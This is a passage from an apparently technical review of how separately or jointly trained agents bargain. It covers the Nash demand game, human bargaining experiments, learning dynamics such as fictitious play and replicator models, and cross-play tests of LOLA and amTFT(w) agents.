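Luce and Raiffa, in an early game theory textbook that Duman and Trockel quote, called the argument ingenious but added, "we fail to see why it is relevant." Duman and Trockel raise a more specific problem by skewing the smoothing. They replace *h* with *h* to the power 1/(2α) for player 1 and 1/(2(1 − α)) for player 2, where α is any number between 0 and 1. If α is above ½, an excessive total is less risky for player 1 than for player 2. For a fixed sum, the equilibrium then approaches a division of α to 1 − α. Every efficient division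 in which both players get something is stable under some smoothing of this kind, so the even split is special because Nash's smoothing is symmetric.

This matters when owners build their own simulators, because agents trained under different uncertainty can learn different divisions. Suppose one owner's simulator has α = 0.6 and another's has α = 0.4, with very little smoothing in either. Each simulator reliably produces a single equilibrium, so all of an owner's runs agree. But if player 1 comes from the first simulator and player 2 from the second, both claim about 0.6 and get nothing. With the roles reversed, both claim about 0.4 and waste 0.2.

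Agents trained in the same simulator can still fail to reach a deal if the real game uses the exact rule instead of the smoothed one. Two agents that trained with ε = 0.01 would each claim about 0.505, for a total of 1.01. They would fail to reach a deal 1% of the time in the smoothed game but every time in the exact game. Their owners would need to round the claims down before using them.

Uncertainty from a common source is more promising. Van Essen (2014), in *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors*, models a buyer and a seller who submit prices through an intermediary that makes random errors in reporting them. The motivating example is an online market whose rounding rules and coding mistakes the participants don't know. Suppose the item is worth 10 to the buyer and nothing to the seller, and each reported price can be off by up to 1 in either direction, with all errors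 equally likely. In the only equilibrium with any trade, the seller asks for about 4.37 and the buyer offers about 5.63. Despite this margin for error, the sale fails about 7% of the time. If errors are at most 0.1, the prices move to about 4.90 and 5.10, and fewer than one sale in a thousand fails.

The agents could even disagree about the size of the errors. A seller that trained with errors of up to 1 would ask for 4.37, and a buyer that trained with errors of up to 0.1 would offer 5.10. They would always trade if the real errors were small, but would fail to trade about 20% of the time if the real errors were as large as 1. Van Essen also finds that equilibria without trade remain, such as a seller asking for 11 and a buyer offering −1, so errors don't rule out complete deadlock.

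Owners may also make different assumptions about what happens after a clash. Anbarci and Boyd (2011), in *Nash demand game and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, study a version in which incompatible claims sometimes lead to a second stage, where one of the two claims is picked at random and carried out. The most robust equilibrium of that game is the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome, not the Nash outcome. In the earlier example of a pie shared with a risk-averse agent, player 1 would claim 0.667 if trained on Nash's version, and player 2 would claim 0.382 if trained on this one. These claims total 1.049, so the agents would fail to agree if the real game had no second stage. Smoothing can coordinate separately trained agents only if their owners already share a model of the uncertainty, including what follows a clash.

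### Two ideas of an equal share

People can reach agreement even when a prize is worth more to one of them than to the other. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe a 1975 experiment by Nydegger and Owen in which ten pairs sat together and divided 60 poker chips. Each chip was worth 1 cent to one player and 2 cents to the other. All ten pairs agreed to give 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so each earned 40 cents.

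In their 1979 experiment, Roth and Malouf had anonymous players bargain by text from separate computer terminals over how to divide lottery tickets. A player who got 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal prize, and pairs that didn't agree in time won nothing. Each player could only win the prize or not, so attitudes to risk didn't matter, and under the Nash rule each player should get half the tickets, whatever the prizes were worth.

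In one game the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. To equalise expected winnings, the player with the smaller prize would have needed 75% of the tickets, 50 percentage points more than the other player. Among 11 pairs who knew both prizes, the average gap was 34.6 points, with a standard deviation of 19.3. Among eight pairs who knew only their own prizes, it was −2.5 points, close to an even split. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, explains that the informed pairs' agreements clustered around two focal points, equal tickets and equal expected winnings, rather than around the average. Across this series of experiments, roughly 10–20% of games ended without agreement.

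A 1981 follow-up stated the prizes in chips. Players who knew how many chips the other could win, but not what those chips were worth, tended to split the tickets evenly. The strategic situation was equivalent, so they could have argued for equal chips just as others had argued for equal money, but equal chips didn't become a rival focal point. Roth takes this as evidence that bargaining positions need a credibility that comes from shared social perceptions. A forecaster could not have predicted from the payoffs and rules alone which of the two arguments people would find worth making.

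Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then tested how the players' knowledge of each other's prizes affected bargaining. One player had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize. They varied whether neither player, only one or both knew both prizes, and whether each player knew what the other had been told. Equal expected winnings (20% of the tickets for the $20 player and 80% for the $5 player) became a focal point only if the $5 player knew both prizes. Disagreement was most frequent, at 33%, when only the $5 player knew both prizes and did not know that the $20 player lacked this information. If the $20 player doubted that the other prize was only $5, the doubt was honest, but the $5 player could not tell it from a bargaining ploy.

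This rate can be compared with the demand game's prediction. If the $20 player claims either 20% or 50% of the tickets, and the $5 player claims either 50% or 80%, then in the mixed equilibrium the $20 player claims 50% with probability 3/8 and the $5 player claims 80% with probability 3/5, so they fail to agree in 22.5% of games. This roughly matches the observed rate, although the real players could talk, unlike those in the model. But the calculation gives the same answer whenever the players consider both focal points, so it misses the effect of their uncertainty about each other's knowledge.

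Part of the equilibrium reasoning holds up. When players lacked common knowledge of what each had been told, informed $5 players won better terms but failed to agree more often, and Roth reports that their average payoff was the same as that of uninformed $5 players. In a mixed equilibrium, the larger and smaller claims also earn the same amount on average. Ideas of fairness seem to have determined which claims the players considered, and the risk of failure seems to have limited how often they made the larger one. Roth had already pursued this combination in *Toward a focal-point theory of bargaining* (1985), which models bargaining as coordination between two focal points.

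Expectations can also come from a player's past. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, imagine someone who has bargained many times with the experimenter's confederates, all of whom let that person take 80%. If the next partner knows this history and both must write down final demands, the partner would take a big risk by demanding more than 20%. Their experiment confirmed that different expectations can sustain different divisions of the same prize. Agents from separate training runs also bring histories to their first meeting, but they may not know each other's. If both have learned to expect 80%, neither has a reason to demand less.

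### Cues that favour one player

Labels and positions can serve as focal points, as fairness can, and they may be easier to study because people have no reason to prefer one label for its own sake. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked pairs to choose between options labelled X and Y, and paid them only if they matched. When both options paid $5 to each player, 76% chose X, enough for 64% of random pairs to match. When each option instead paid $5.10 to one player and $5 to the other, with a different player favoured by each option, only 52% chose X. The expected matching rate fell to 38%, below the 50% that players would have achieved by choosing at random.

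Isoni and colleagues report in their review that when the larger payoff was $5.10, players whom the label favoured chose X less often than the others did. When it was $6 or $10, most players in both roles chose the option that paid them more. Both patterns lead to mismatches. Crawford and his co-authors suggest two explanations. In level-*k* thinking, people assume their opponents reason one step less deeply than they do, and respond accordingly. In team reasoning, people ask what rule would serve the pair best if both followed it. Raising the stakes doesn't seem to help. According to the review, a later experiment tripled all the payoffs and found no greater use of labels when interests conflicted.

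Players coordinated better when the game was presented more naturally. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, showed players a board with valuable discs and a home base for each player. Each player privately claimed discs, and both got nothing if they claimed any disc in common. In some games each disc lay nearer to one base, which suggested that players should take the disc closest to them, while in others the positions gave no such hint. With two discs of equal value, players could expect to earn 84.4% of the available money when closeness suggested a division and 46.7% when it didn't. These shares are essentially the rates of agreement, because every agreement in a two-disc game hands out both discs.

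Closeness still helped when the discs had somewhat different values, but it helped less as the difference grew. The table compares failure rates in both experiments with the rate predicted by the mixed equilibrium. If an agreement pays *L* to one player and *S* to the other, each player in that equilibrium holds out for *L* with probability *L*/(*L* + *S*), and they fail to agree with probability (*L*² + *S*²)/(*L* + *S*)².

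| Game | Payoffs from agreement | Predicted failures | Observed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled options | 5.10 and 5 | 50% | 62% |
| Labelled options | 6 and 5 | 50% | 54% |
| Labelled options | 10 and 5 | 56% | 53% |
| Discs, no spatial cue | 6 and 5 | 50% | 51% |
| Discs, no spatial cue | 8 and 3 | 60% | 54% |
| Discs, no spatial cue | 10 and 1 | 83% | 65% |
| Discs, closeness cue | 6 and 5 | 50% | 35% |
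| Discs, closeness cue | 8 and 3 | 60% | 49% |
| Discs, closeness cue | 10 and 1 | 83% | 63% |

Focal points therefore become less effective as payoffs become more unequal. Closeness still prevented about a third of the failures when the discs were worth 6 and 5, but it made no significant difference when they were worth 10 and 1.

Unequal payoffs are also less of an obstacle than opposed preferences. Isoni and colleagues describe a "pizza night" game in which both agreements pay the same player more, so the players earn unequal amounts but don't disagree about where to meet. People agreed more often in this game than when preferences were opposed, even with payoffs of 17 and 4. Hiding the payoffs did not restore coordination. Players who knew only their own disc values claimed the near disc less often than players in the corresponding game where everyone could see the conflict. Owners who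 conceal their agents' preferences may therefore not make agreement easier.

### Which explanation fits the failures

The mixed equilibrium predicts most accurately when nothing distinguishes the players or the agreements. It predicts the results of the disc game without a cue almost exactly when the values are 6 and 5. It also fits a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues, which Isoni and colleagues summarise, where an agreement paid 600 points to one player and 200 to the other. In equilibrium, each player holds out with probability ¾, so the pair should reach the first player's favourite agreement in 3/16 of games, or 19%, which is the rate Cooper and colleagues observed.

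After small changes to the setting, the prediction no longer fit. The rate rose to 62% when the first player moved earlier without the second seeing the move, and to 96% when the first player could send a non-binding message. Neither player learns anything about the other's choice from an unseen earlier move, so standard theory predicts that it will have no effect. It raised the rate because it made one player stand out. Two agents with clearly different roles might coordinate in the same way if both had learned to treat the same role as the leading one.

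The equilibrium also gets the effect of inequality wrong. In the labelled games, it predicts slightly more failures as the larger payoff grows, but the observed rate fell from 62% to 53%. In the disc games without a cue, failures increased, but much less than predicted. With values of 10 and 1, equilibrium players would claim the larger disc 91% of the time. The observed failure rate corresponds to claiming it about 77% of the time, so people yielded more often than predicted.

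Conflicting principles can cause failures even when the players' interests hardly conflict. In one experiment that Isoni and colleagues review, players chose between payoffs of (7, 6) and (6, 6). The first option gave a higher total and left neither player worse off, while the second was equal. The second player earned 6 either way and so had no material reason to prefer one option. In both roles, 60% chose the first and 40% the second. The formula for separately trained agents gives a clash rate of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. In *Normative Conflict and History Dependence*, an experiment with repeated coordination games, pairs coordinated in less than half of the cases in which equality and efficiency pointed to different outcomes. Of the pairs that coordinated, most chose equal payoffs or a compromise, and very few chose the efficient outcome. Players also carried a principle from one game into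 later ones.

Competing principles explain the lottery experiments and this last group of results better than mixed equilibria do, but they don't explain everything. Subjects in the ten-cent experiment didn't need a principle of justice to choose between X and Y, and their failures look more like the result of second-guessing one another. A forecaster couldn't have calculated the failure rate from the payoffs in either case. The demand game becomes useful once the forecaster knows how often each side will make each claim, which requires a survey or an experiment for people and a set of finished runs for trained agents.

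## Testing agents that learn together

Agents that learn together keep changing their claims in response to each other. Mixed-equilibrium failure rates don't account for this because they describe a game played only once. If the adjustment works, a pair that would often fail to agree in a one-shot game should stop failing after some practice.

### Replying to the partner's record

Fictitious play is a simple model of such practice. Each player counts the partner's past claims, treats their frequencies as the probabilities of the partner's next claim, and makes the claim that would earn the most on average. Suppose two players divide a prize of 10 and open with claims of 8 and 7.

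| Round | Player 1's claim | Player 2's claim | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3, 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 0, 0 |
| 4 and later | 3 | 7 | 3, 7 |

After round 1, player 1 expects a claim of 7 and asks for 3, while player 2 expects 8 and asks for 2. Player 1 has then seen 7 once and 2 once. Claiming 3 would earn 3 for certain, but claiming 8 would succeed half the time and earn 4 on average. Player 2 can likewise claim 2 for certain or claim 7 and earn 3.5 on average, so both raise their claims and clash again. After round 3, player 1 expects only 2.67 on average from claiming 8 and goes back to 3. Player 2 still expects 2.33 from claiming 7, more than the certain 2, and keeps claiming 7. Both repeat these claims in every later round because each result reinforces their expectations.

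The opening claims determine how much each player gets. If the players open with 8 and 5 instead, they reach an even split in round 3 and stay there.

*Fictitious play property of the Nash demand game* (2014) proved that almost every process of this kind converges to a pure equilibrium, meaning one in which neither player randomises. The exceptions include two players who both open with 6 and both make the larger claim whenever the two claims look equally good. Both claim 6 in rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on, and 4 in all other rounds, so they clash a third of the time and never divide the prize exactly. Their frequencies approach the mixed equilibrium, in which each player claims 6 with probability ⅓. But that equilibrium predicts a clash in only one game in nine, because it assumes that the players choose independently.

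If the players break the tie in round 4 differently, so that one claims 6 and the other 4, they keep that agreement from then on. A little randomness in training would therefore usually end this deadlock.

Suppose two players choose only their opening claims, knowing that fictitious play will determine the later ones. In's earlier paper, *A Fictitious Play of the Nash Demand Game Implements the Nash Bargaining Solution* (2004), found that if the players are patient, all the approximate equilibria of this opening game lie close to the Nash solution. Learning can therefore favour a particular division, but only if both sides foresee how the learning will go.

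### A shared record of past bargains

Young's *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993) replaces the fixed pair with two large populations. Agastya (1994), in *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes*, describes the procedure, called adaptive play. In each period, one member of each population meets one member of the other. Each looks at a random sample of recent bargains and makes the claim that would have earned the most against the other side's claims in that sample. If all the bargains on record are the same exact division, every sample shows that division and the players repeat it, which Agastya calls a convention. As long as each player samples less than half of the record, the process is certain to reach a convention, but it could be any division.

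Young then adds rare errors, which make some conventions last longer than others. In one convention, population X claims 6 and population Y claims 4. If a few members of Y mistakenly claim 5, a member of X whose sample contains a fraction *p* of these errors can expect 6(1 − *p*) from claiming 6, but is sure to get 5 from claiming 5. Claiming 5 is better once *p* exceeds 1/6. If members of X mistakenly claim 7, members of Y do better by lowering their claim to 3 only once *p* exceeds 1/4. The convention is therefore most likely to break down because X, the side with the larger share, lowers its claim. At 5–5, neither side gains by lowering its claim until *p* exceeds 1/5, so the even split is the hardest to dislodge.

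More generally, if claims change in small steps of size δ, a player whose share *x* is worth *v*(*x*) lowers its claim when errors make up about δ*v*′(*x*)/*v*(*x*) of the sample. Under the most durable convention, this threshold is equal for both sides, which is also the condition that maximizes the product of their payoffs. As errors become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time in the long run near the Nash solution.

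The threshold is a fraction of the sample, so players who sample more past bargains need to see more errors before they concede. If members of X sample twice as many bargains as members of Y, and both groups value money in the same way, X ends up with two-thirds of the prize.

Small changes to the model shift the division. In Agastya's version, players with compatible claims also receive part of what is left unclaimed. A population that collects more of the leftovers does better in a single encounter but gets less in the long run, because its members lose less by conceding and so concede more readily. If X receives half of any leftovers and Y receives none, X gets only one-third in the long-run division.

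The type of error also affects which outcome players reach. *Equilibrium selection in bargaining models* (Binmore, Samuelson and Young, 2003) showed that random errors lead contract games to the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome instead of the Nash outcome. If players err only by asking for more, as Naidu and colleagues assume, equally large populations reach the Nash outcome in contract games too. In their three-contract example, restricting errors this way changes the long-run payoffs from (12, 20) to (5, 60).

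Naidu and colleagues also find that smaller populations have an advantage, because fewer of their members have to ask for more at the same time to change what the other side expects. Their formula for the demand game gives two-thirds of a fixed sum to a population half the size of the other.

All these models remove disagreement by giving players a shared history. Without one, experience can make disagreement more likely. Suppose one pair uses fictitious play for 100 rounds after opening with 8 and 7, and settles on 3–7 as in the table. Another pair does the same after opening with 7 and 8, and settles on 7–3. If the two players who get 7 then meet, both claim 7, because each has seen a partner claim 3 in 98 of 100 rounds. They fail to agree 131 times in a row before either finds it better to ask for less.

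### Populations that stay divided

Agreement is also less certain when agents meet strangers and imitate whoever does well. Alexander and Skyrms (1999) study this in *Bargaining with Neighbors* using the replicator dynamics, a model from biology. In this model, each member of a very large population makes a fixed claim against random partners, and claims that earn more than the population average become more common.

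Suppose half the population claims ⅓ of the prize and half claims ⅔. A claim of ⅓ always succeeds and earns ⅓. A claim of ⅔ succeeds in half of all meetings, so it also earns ⅓ on average. If the share of people claiming ⅔ rose to 60%, they would earn only about 0.27 on average and their numbers would fall again. A newcomer who claimed ½ of the prize would succeed only against people who claim ⅓, and would earn ¼ on average. The population is therefore stable, although a quarter of its meetings pair two people who both claim ⅔ and get nothing.

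Alexander and Skyrms tested how often populations end up like this by starting 100,000 of them at random in a game about dividing ten dimes. Ten dimes can't be divided into thirds, so the closest mixtures are 4–6 and 3–7. The last column gives the failure rate of the matching mixed equilibrium, which is also the rate at which members of the divided population make incompatible demands.

| Final claims in the population | Share of starting points | Meetings without agreement |
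|---|---|---|
| Everyone claims 5 | 62.2% | 0% |
| 4 and 6 | 27.5% | 11% |
| 3 and 7 | 8.8% | 33% |
| 2 and 8 | 1.5% | 56% |
| 1 and 9 | under 0.1% | 79% |

Nearly 38% of starting points lead to lasting disagreement, but mostly of the milder kind. Averaged over all starting points, about 7% of meetings fail. A forecaster who assumed the 3–7 equilibrium would predict a 33% failure rate, which is correct for fewer than one in ten populations.

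Occasional experiments with other claims can end the split in a divided population, though this may take a very long time. Alexander and Skyrms calculate that in a population of 10,000 with claims of 4 and 6, 1,334 of those who claim 6 would have to try 5 at the same moment. Claiming 5 yields more only if over 80% of partners claim 5 or less, and at the start only two-thirds do.

Meeting the same neighbours repeatedly has a much larger effect. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 agents on a grid, where each bargained with the eight around it and then copied the most successful. The even split took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average. When agents were given new random neighbours every generation, the even split took over in only 68% of runs. With fixed neighbours, a small cluster of agents who each claim 5 can profit by bargaining with one another, and the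 cluster then spreads from its edges.

Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, gave each agent a private memory of its past opponents instead of a common record. Agents could claim 30%, 50% or 70%, and usually chose the best reply to what they remembered. Some populations soon settled on 50%, while others fell into what the paper calls a fractious state, in which agents switched between 30% and 70% and never learned to compromise. One such state lasted more than a billion periods. Its agents received about a quarter of the prize on average, close to the 30% they would earn in the mixed equilibrium with the same two claims.

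The even split is still the most stable outcome in this model in the long run, but the time needed to reach it grows exponentially with memory length and the number of agents. With only ten agents, a memory of 13 encounters and a 10% chance of choosing at random, reaching it takes more than 100,000 periods on average. A long-run theorem is therefore little help in predicting the state of a training run that ends much sooner.

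Making some agents more accommodating does not necessarily reduce disagreement. In *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm*, Dawid and Dermietzel (2004) simulated 100 agents that copied successful strategies and occasionally tried new ones. When every agent made a fixed claim, the population quickly settled on equal shares. When Dawid and Dermietzel added a responsive strategy that recognises the partner's claim and takes whatever remains, long spells of unequal claims and disagreement kept returning. Responsive agents split evenly with one another, but they also give greedy partners whatever they demand. Once responsive agents make up more than half of an otherwise fair population, an agent that always demands everything earns more than the usual half. These greedy agents then multiply until they meet each other, and fail to agree, too often to keep that advantage.

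### Learning firms with unequal costs

In the models above, agents can observe or sample other agents' claims and calculate a best reply. Reinforcement learners have to learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries a random one, and updates the chosen action's estimate after seeing the result.

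Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025), in *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two firms that sold the same product and learned through Q-learning. In every period each firm saw both firms' previous outputs and chose how much to produce. The price was 91 minus their total output. Both firms could profit by limiting output, but when their costs differed they preferred different ways of sharing the gain. Unit costs started at 19 for both firms, and the gap widened in six steps to costs of 1 and 37. Martin and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each pair of costs, each lasting until neither firm's best actions had changed for 100,000 periods.

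The firms learned to limit their total output to around 40, compared with 48 in the equilibrium of the one-period game, and their average profits were close to the Pareto-optimal frontier at every level of inequality. People did worse in a similar experiment by Fischer and Normann, where those playing firms with unequal costs failed to keep output low unless they could communicate.

Martin and colleagues compared the profits with several bargaining solutions. The best match was equal relative gains, under which both firms earn the same multiple of their disagreement profits, defined here as the most each could earn if its rival produced as much as possible. The average squared error for total profit was 654 under this rule, 7,945 for the one-period equilibrium and 145,750 for an equal split of profits. However, a version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule had an error of 823, so total profit barely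 distinguishes it from equal relative gains. The case for equal relative gains also relies on the individual firms' average profits, which were close to its predictions.

These results call for caution because they are averages over 1,000 runs, and different runs may have favoured different firms. Martin and colleagues' claim that both firms earned well above the one-period equilibrium at every level of inequality also cannot be right for the most unequal pair. Total profit for that pair was about 1,800, the same as in the one-period equilibrium (42² + 6²), so one firm could gain only at the other's expense.

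When Martin and colleagues removed the firms' memory of past outputs, profits fell close to the one-period equilibrium. With memory, a firm can react if its rival produces more. In over 60% of runs, neither firm could have profited from a one-off increase in output, given how the other would have reacted.

This game is also more forgiving than the demand game. If the firms produce slightly too much, the price falls slightly, so each firm learns something from a small change. In the demand game, both agents get nothing whether their claims exceed the prize by 1 or by 8.

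### Learning to take turns

Agents that compete for an indivisible prize can share it by taking turns. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether Q-learners would learn to do so. In each episode, between two and ten agents race to a single prize by choosing to move or stay. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. Agents that tie get a smaller reward, but if every agent in the game arrives at once, none of them gets anything. With two agents, this resembles a demand game in which each either claims everything or gives way.

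Papadopoulos and colleagues scored each group by how many of its agents would have to take perfect turns to coordinate equally well. A score of 50% for ten agents means they did as well as a group in which five take turns winning and the other five never win. The table shows results for agents that could see who won the previous episode. The scores for random play come from applying the paper's formula to its random baseline.

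| Number of agents | Q-learners | Random play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 70% |
| 3 | 38% | 60% |
| 5 | 25% | 49% |
| 8 | 22% | 38% |
| 10 | 22% | 33% |

The learners did worse than chance in every group, but ordinary fairness measures did not show this. With five agents, the lowest total reward was 96% of the highest, because repeated ties can give all agents about the same reward.

A score can be low without disagreement, because if one agent wins every time, the score is poor but no reward is lost. In this experiment, though, the learners also lost rewards. Two agents moving at random collected 82% of the available total, while the Q-learners collected at most 68% in any configuration. For a pair of Q-learners, this means neither agent received a reward in about a third or more of episodes.

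Coordination improved early in training and then declined as the agents explored less. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the agents could not connect giving way now with winning several episodes later, and that they may have become stuck in a poor pattern when they all stopped exploring at the same time. With more than three agents, an agent that knows only the last winner cannot work out whose turn it is.

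The results may not extend to other learning methods. A deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, did no better in a test with three agents, but Papadopoulos and colleagues leave open whether more sophisticated methods would do better. The two-agent groups also trained for 1,000 episodes, far fewer than the firms in the output experiment.

### Agents that never adjust

Bargaining can break down completely if neither agent responds to failure. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulated a game with the same payoffs as the symmetric concert game, in which a meeting gives 3 to the player whose favourite place it is and 2 to the other. One type of agent, the "Aware Human", knows all the payoffs and assumes that its partner will make the best reply to whatever it does, so it always goes to its own favourite place. Two such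 agents went to different places and earned 0 in every round, because their calculation ignored past results.

The same inflexibility helped the fixed agent when its partner could learn. Q-learners gave way, and the fixed agent then received 3 in nearly every round while the learner received 2. Learning on one side was therefore enough to prevent breakdown. Two ordinary Q-learners with no memory of past rounds also settled on one of the meeting places.

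When Waldner and colleagues let the agents remember two rounds, some pairs ended up choosing each place half the time. Agents could produce these frequencies with or without coordinating. Perfect turn-taking would give each agent an average payoff of 2.5, while independent coin tosses would give each 1.25.

### When the one-shot rate survives training

The one-shot demand game usually overestimates how often two agents fail to agree when they train only with each other. If one agent lowers its demand, it gets a deal and changes what its partner expects, which makes the same agreement more likely next time. The game still lists the possible agreements, but it is harder to predict which one the pair will reach, because that depends on opening claims, memory and costs, none of which appear in the mixed equilibrium.

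The predicted rate of bargaining failure is more likely to hold when partners keep changing. In a large population, an agent that backs down will next meet a stranger whose claim has nothing to do with that concession. Agents that demand large shares and agents that demand small ones can therefore coexist indefinitely, in the proportions that the mixed equilibrium predicts. The number of agents matters less than how often the same ones meet, since 10,000 agents with fixed neighbours nearly always agreed on equal shares. Sharing a single prize among many agents is a separate difficulty, because each additional agent makes the rotation of turns longer and harder to learn.

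Exploration can break a symmetrical deadlock and introduce a compromise that no agent was trying, but agents that all stop exploring at once may keep whatever poor strategies they have at that point. A useful test would therefore count failures after exploration has ended, compare them with random play, and report results for fixed and changing partners separately.

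## Testing agents that were trained apart

Agents trained together usually settle on some agreement, so their training results are weak evidence of how they will do with agents trained separately. Garrido-Merchán points out that the training objective does not record which of several equally good solutions a run has reached. The only way to find out whether agents from two runs are compatible is to have them play each other.

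### Pairing policies from different runs

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) tested agents that were trained apart in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. One type of agent coordinated well with its training partner but failed with every agent of the same type from another training run.

A cross-play test for bargaining has four steps:

1. Train many runs for each norm, changing the random seed each time.
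2. Let the agents from each run play each other, and record which agreement they reach as well as how much they earn.
3. Pair player 1 from each run with player 2 from every other run.
4. Report the pairs that share a norm separately from those that don't.

The last step matters because a single average may not describe either group. Suppose two runs of the asymmetric concert game settle on Bach and a third settles on Stravinsky. Of the six possible pairings across runs, the two between the Bach runs always succeed and the other four always fail, for an average success rate of 33%.

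In shared-reward games, researchers often average over the two ways of seating a pair. If *J*(*i*, *j*) is the reward when player 1 comes from run *i* and player 2 from run *j*, Wolski and colleagues define the cross-play score of the two runs as

½[*J*(*i*, *j*) + *J*(*j*, *i*)].

A bargaining test should record each player's payoff separately for both assignments of the agents to the two roles, because a pair can do well in one assignment and badly in the other.

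Twenty runs give 380 pairings, but each run takes part in 38 of them, so the pairings are not independent observations. Wolski and colleagues found that three of the eight runs of one program were noticeably weak, and that cross-play scores tend to cluster at several levels rather than around one average. They therefore used each run only once per comparison when estimating uncertainty, and trained enough runs to capture the different levels.

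Some learning methods have no named norm, so the tester has to work out which runs share a convention. *ConventionPlay* (2026) does this from the table of cross-play scores. It treats a convention as a set of policies and judges two policies compatible if they earn a high joint return. In its shared-reward tasks, it found clusters of policies that worked well with each other but badly with the rest.

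### LOLA: anticipating the partner's learning

Stastny and colleagues applied this kind of test to two learning methods that produce cooperation in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. One is learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). LOLA has no explicit welfare function, and each agent tries only to increase its own reward.

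An ordinary learner treats its partner as fixed. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ are their expected payoffs, agent 1 changes θ₁ in whatever direction raises *V*₁ fastest. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take an ordinary learning step of its own,

Δθ₂ = η∇₂*V*₂,

where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂ and η is the size of the step. The LOLA agent then tries to raise *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after the partner has learned. For small steps, this is approximately *V*₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂*V*₁. Differentiating the second part through the partner's step gives the LOLA update:

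θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁*V*₁ + δη(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂

The first term after θ₁ is ordinary learning with step size δ. In the last term, ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ describes how a change in agent 1's policy would alter agent 2's learning, and ∇₂*V*₁ describes how a change in agent 2's policy would affect agent 1's payoff.

Foerster and colleagues found that this extra term changes the outcome of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Ordinary learners ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA agents sustained cooperation with tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move.

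The same term can stop agents from coordinating in a bargaining problem. Suppose the asymmetric concert game is played only once and the agents adjust their probabilities of choosing Bach directly, both starting at 50%. Two ordinary learners taking small steps both end up at Bach. Two LOLA agents with η = 1 each end up at their own favourite concert and stay there. Player 1's update includes the effect that choosing Bach more often has in teaching player 2 to choose it, and player 2's update does the same for Stravinsky. Each agent therefore keeps updating as if the other will give way. If only one of them uses LOLA, that agent gets its favourite.

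*COLA* (2022) describes this kind of behaviour as "arrogant", because each LOLA agent assumes it can shape a naive partner without having to adapt to being shaped. *LOQA* (2024) lists COLA among several methods that try to correct LOLA's shortcomings. But these methods work by influencing how a partner learns, so they can't influence a stranger that has finished training in this way.

### amTFT(w): enforcing a chosen norm

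The second method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), starts from a norm. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduced amTFT, which extends tit-for-tat to games in which cooperating and defecting are long sequences of moves.

Before deployment, the agent learns a cooperative policy for both players, which maximises the sum of their payoffs, and a separate punishment policy. It starts play with the cooperative policy. After each move, it estimates how much more the partner gained than the partner would have by cooperating, and adds the difference to a running total called the debit. If the debit passes a threshold, the agent punishes the partner for long enough to make the deviation unprofitable, then goes back to cooperating.

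Stastny and colleagues generalised this to amTFT(w), in which the cooperative policy can maximise any welfare function *w*. They used two. One was the utilitarian sum, and the other was an inequity-averse function,

*w*(π) = *V*₁ + *V*₂ − β · E|*e*₁ − *e*₂|,

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are running totals of each player's rewards that give recent rewards more weight, and β sets the penalty for inequality. In the asymmetric concert game, Bach pays (4, 1) and Stravinsky pays (2, 2). If the gap were measured one round at a time, Bach would score 5 − 3β and Stravinsky would score 4, so any β above ⅓ would favour Stravinsky.

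They also made punishment harsher by having the agent minimise the partner's reward instead of playing selfishly, as the original agent does. They simplified the debit to the difference between the reward for the partner's actual move and the reward for the cooperative one. Simulating many future moves had made the estimate so noisy that agents detected defection where there was none.

Each amTFT(w) agent follows a single norm throughout. It can switch between cooperating and punishing, but it cannot change what it counts as cooperation.

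### Four games and a common score

Stastny and colleagues chose games that separate the temptation to betray a partner from disagreement about norms.

| Game | Can a player gain by betraying a cooperative partner? | Do reasonable norms conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated asymmetric concert game | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

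In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid picking up red and blue coins. Taking any coin earns a player 1, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Both do best if each leaves the other's coins alone. If both take every coin they can, half the coins go to the wrong player and rewards average 0.

In the asymmetric Coin Game, which was new, two coins appear at once. The players can collect the Cooperation coin only by moving onto it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the Disagreement coin. Total reward is highest if the players always take the Cooperation coin. Under a norm that also takes equality into account, the player who gains less from the Cooperation coin can occasionally take a Disagreement coin without being punished.

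To compare games with different payoffs, Stastny and colleagues gave each pair of policies π a normalised score:

Score(π) = max over *w* in *W* of [*w*(π) − *w*(π*ᵈ*)] / [max *w* − *w*(π*ᵈ*)]

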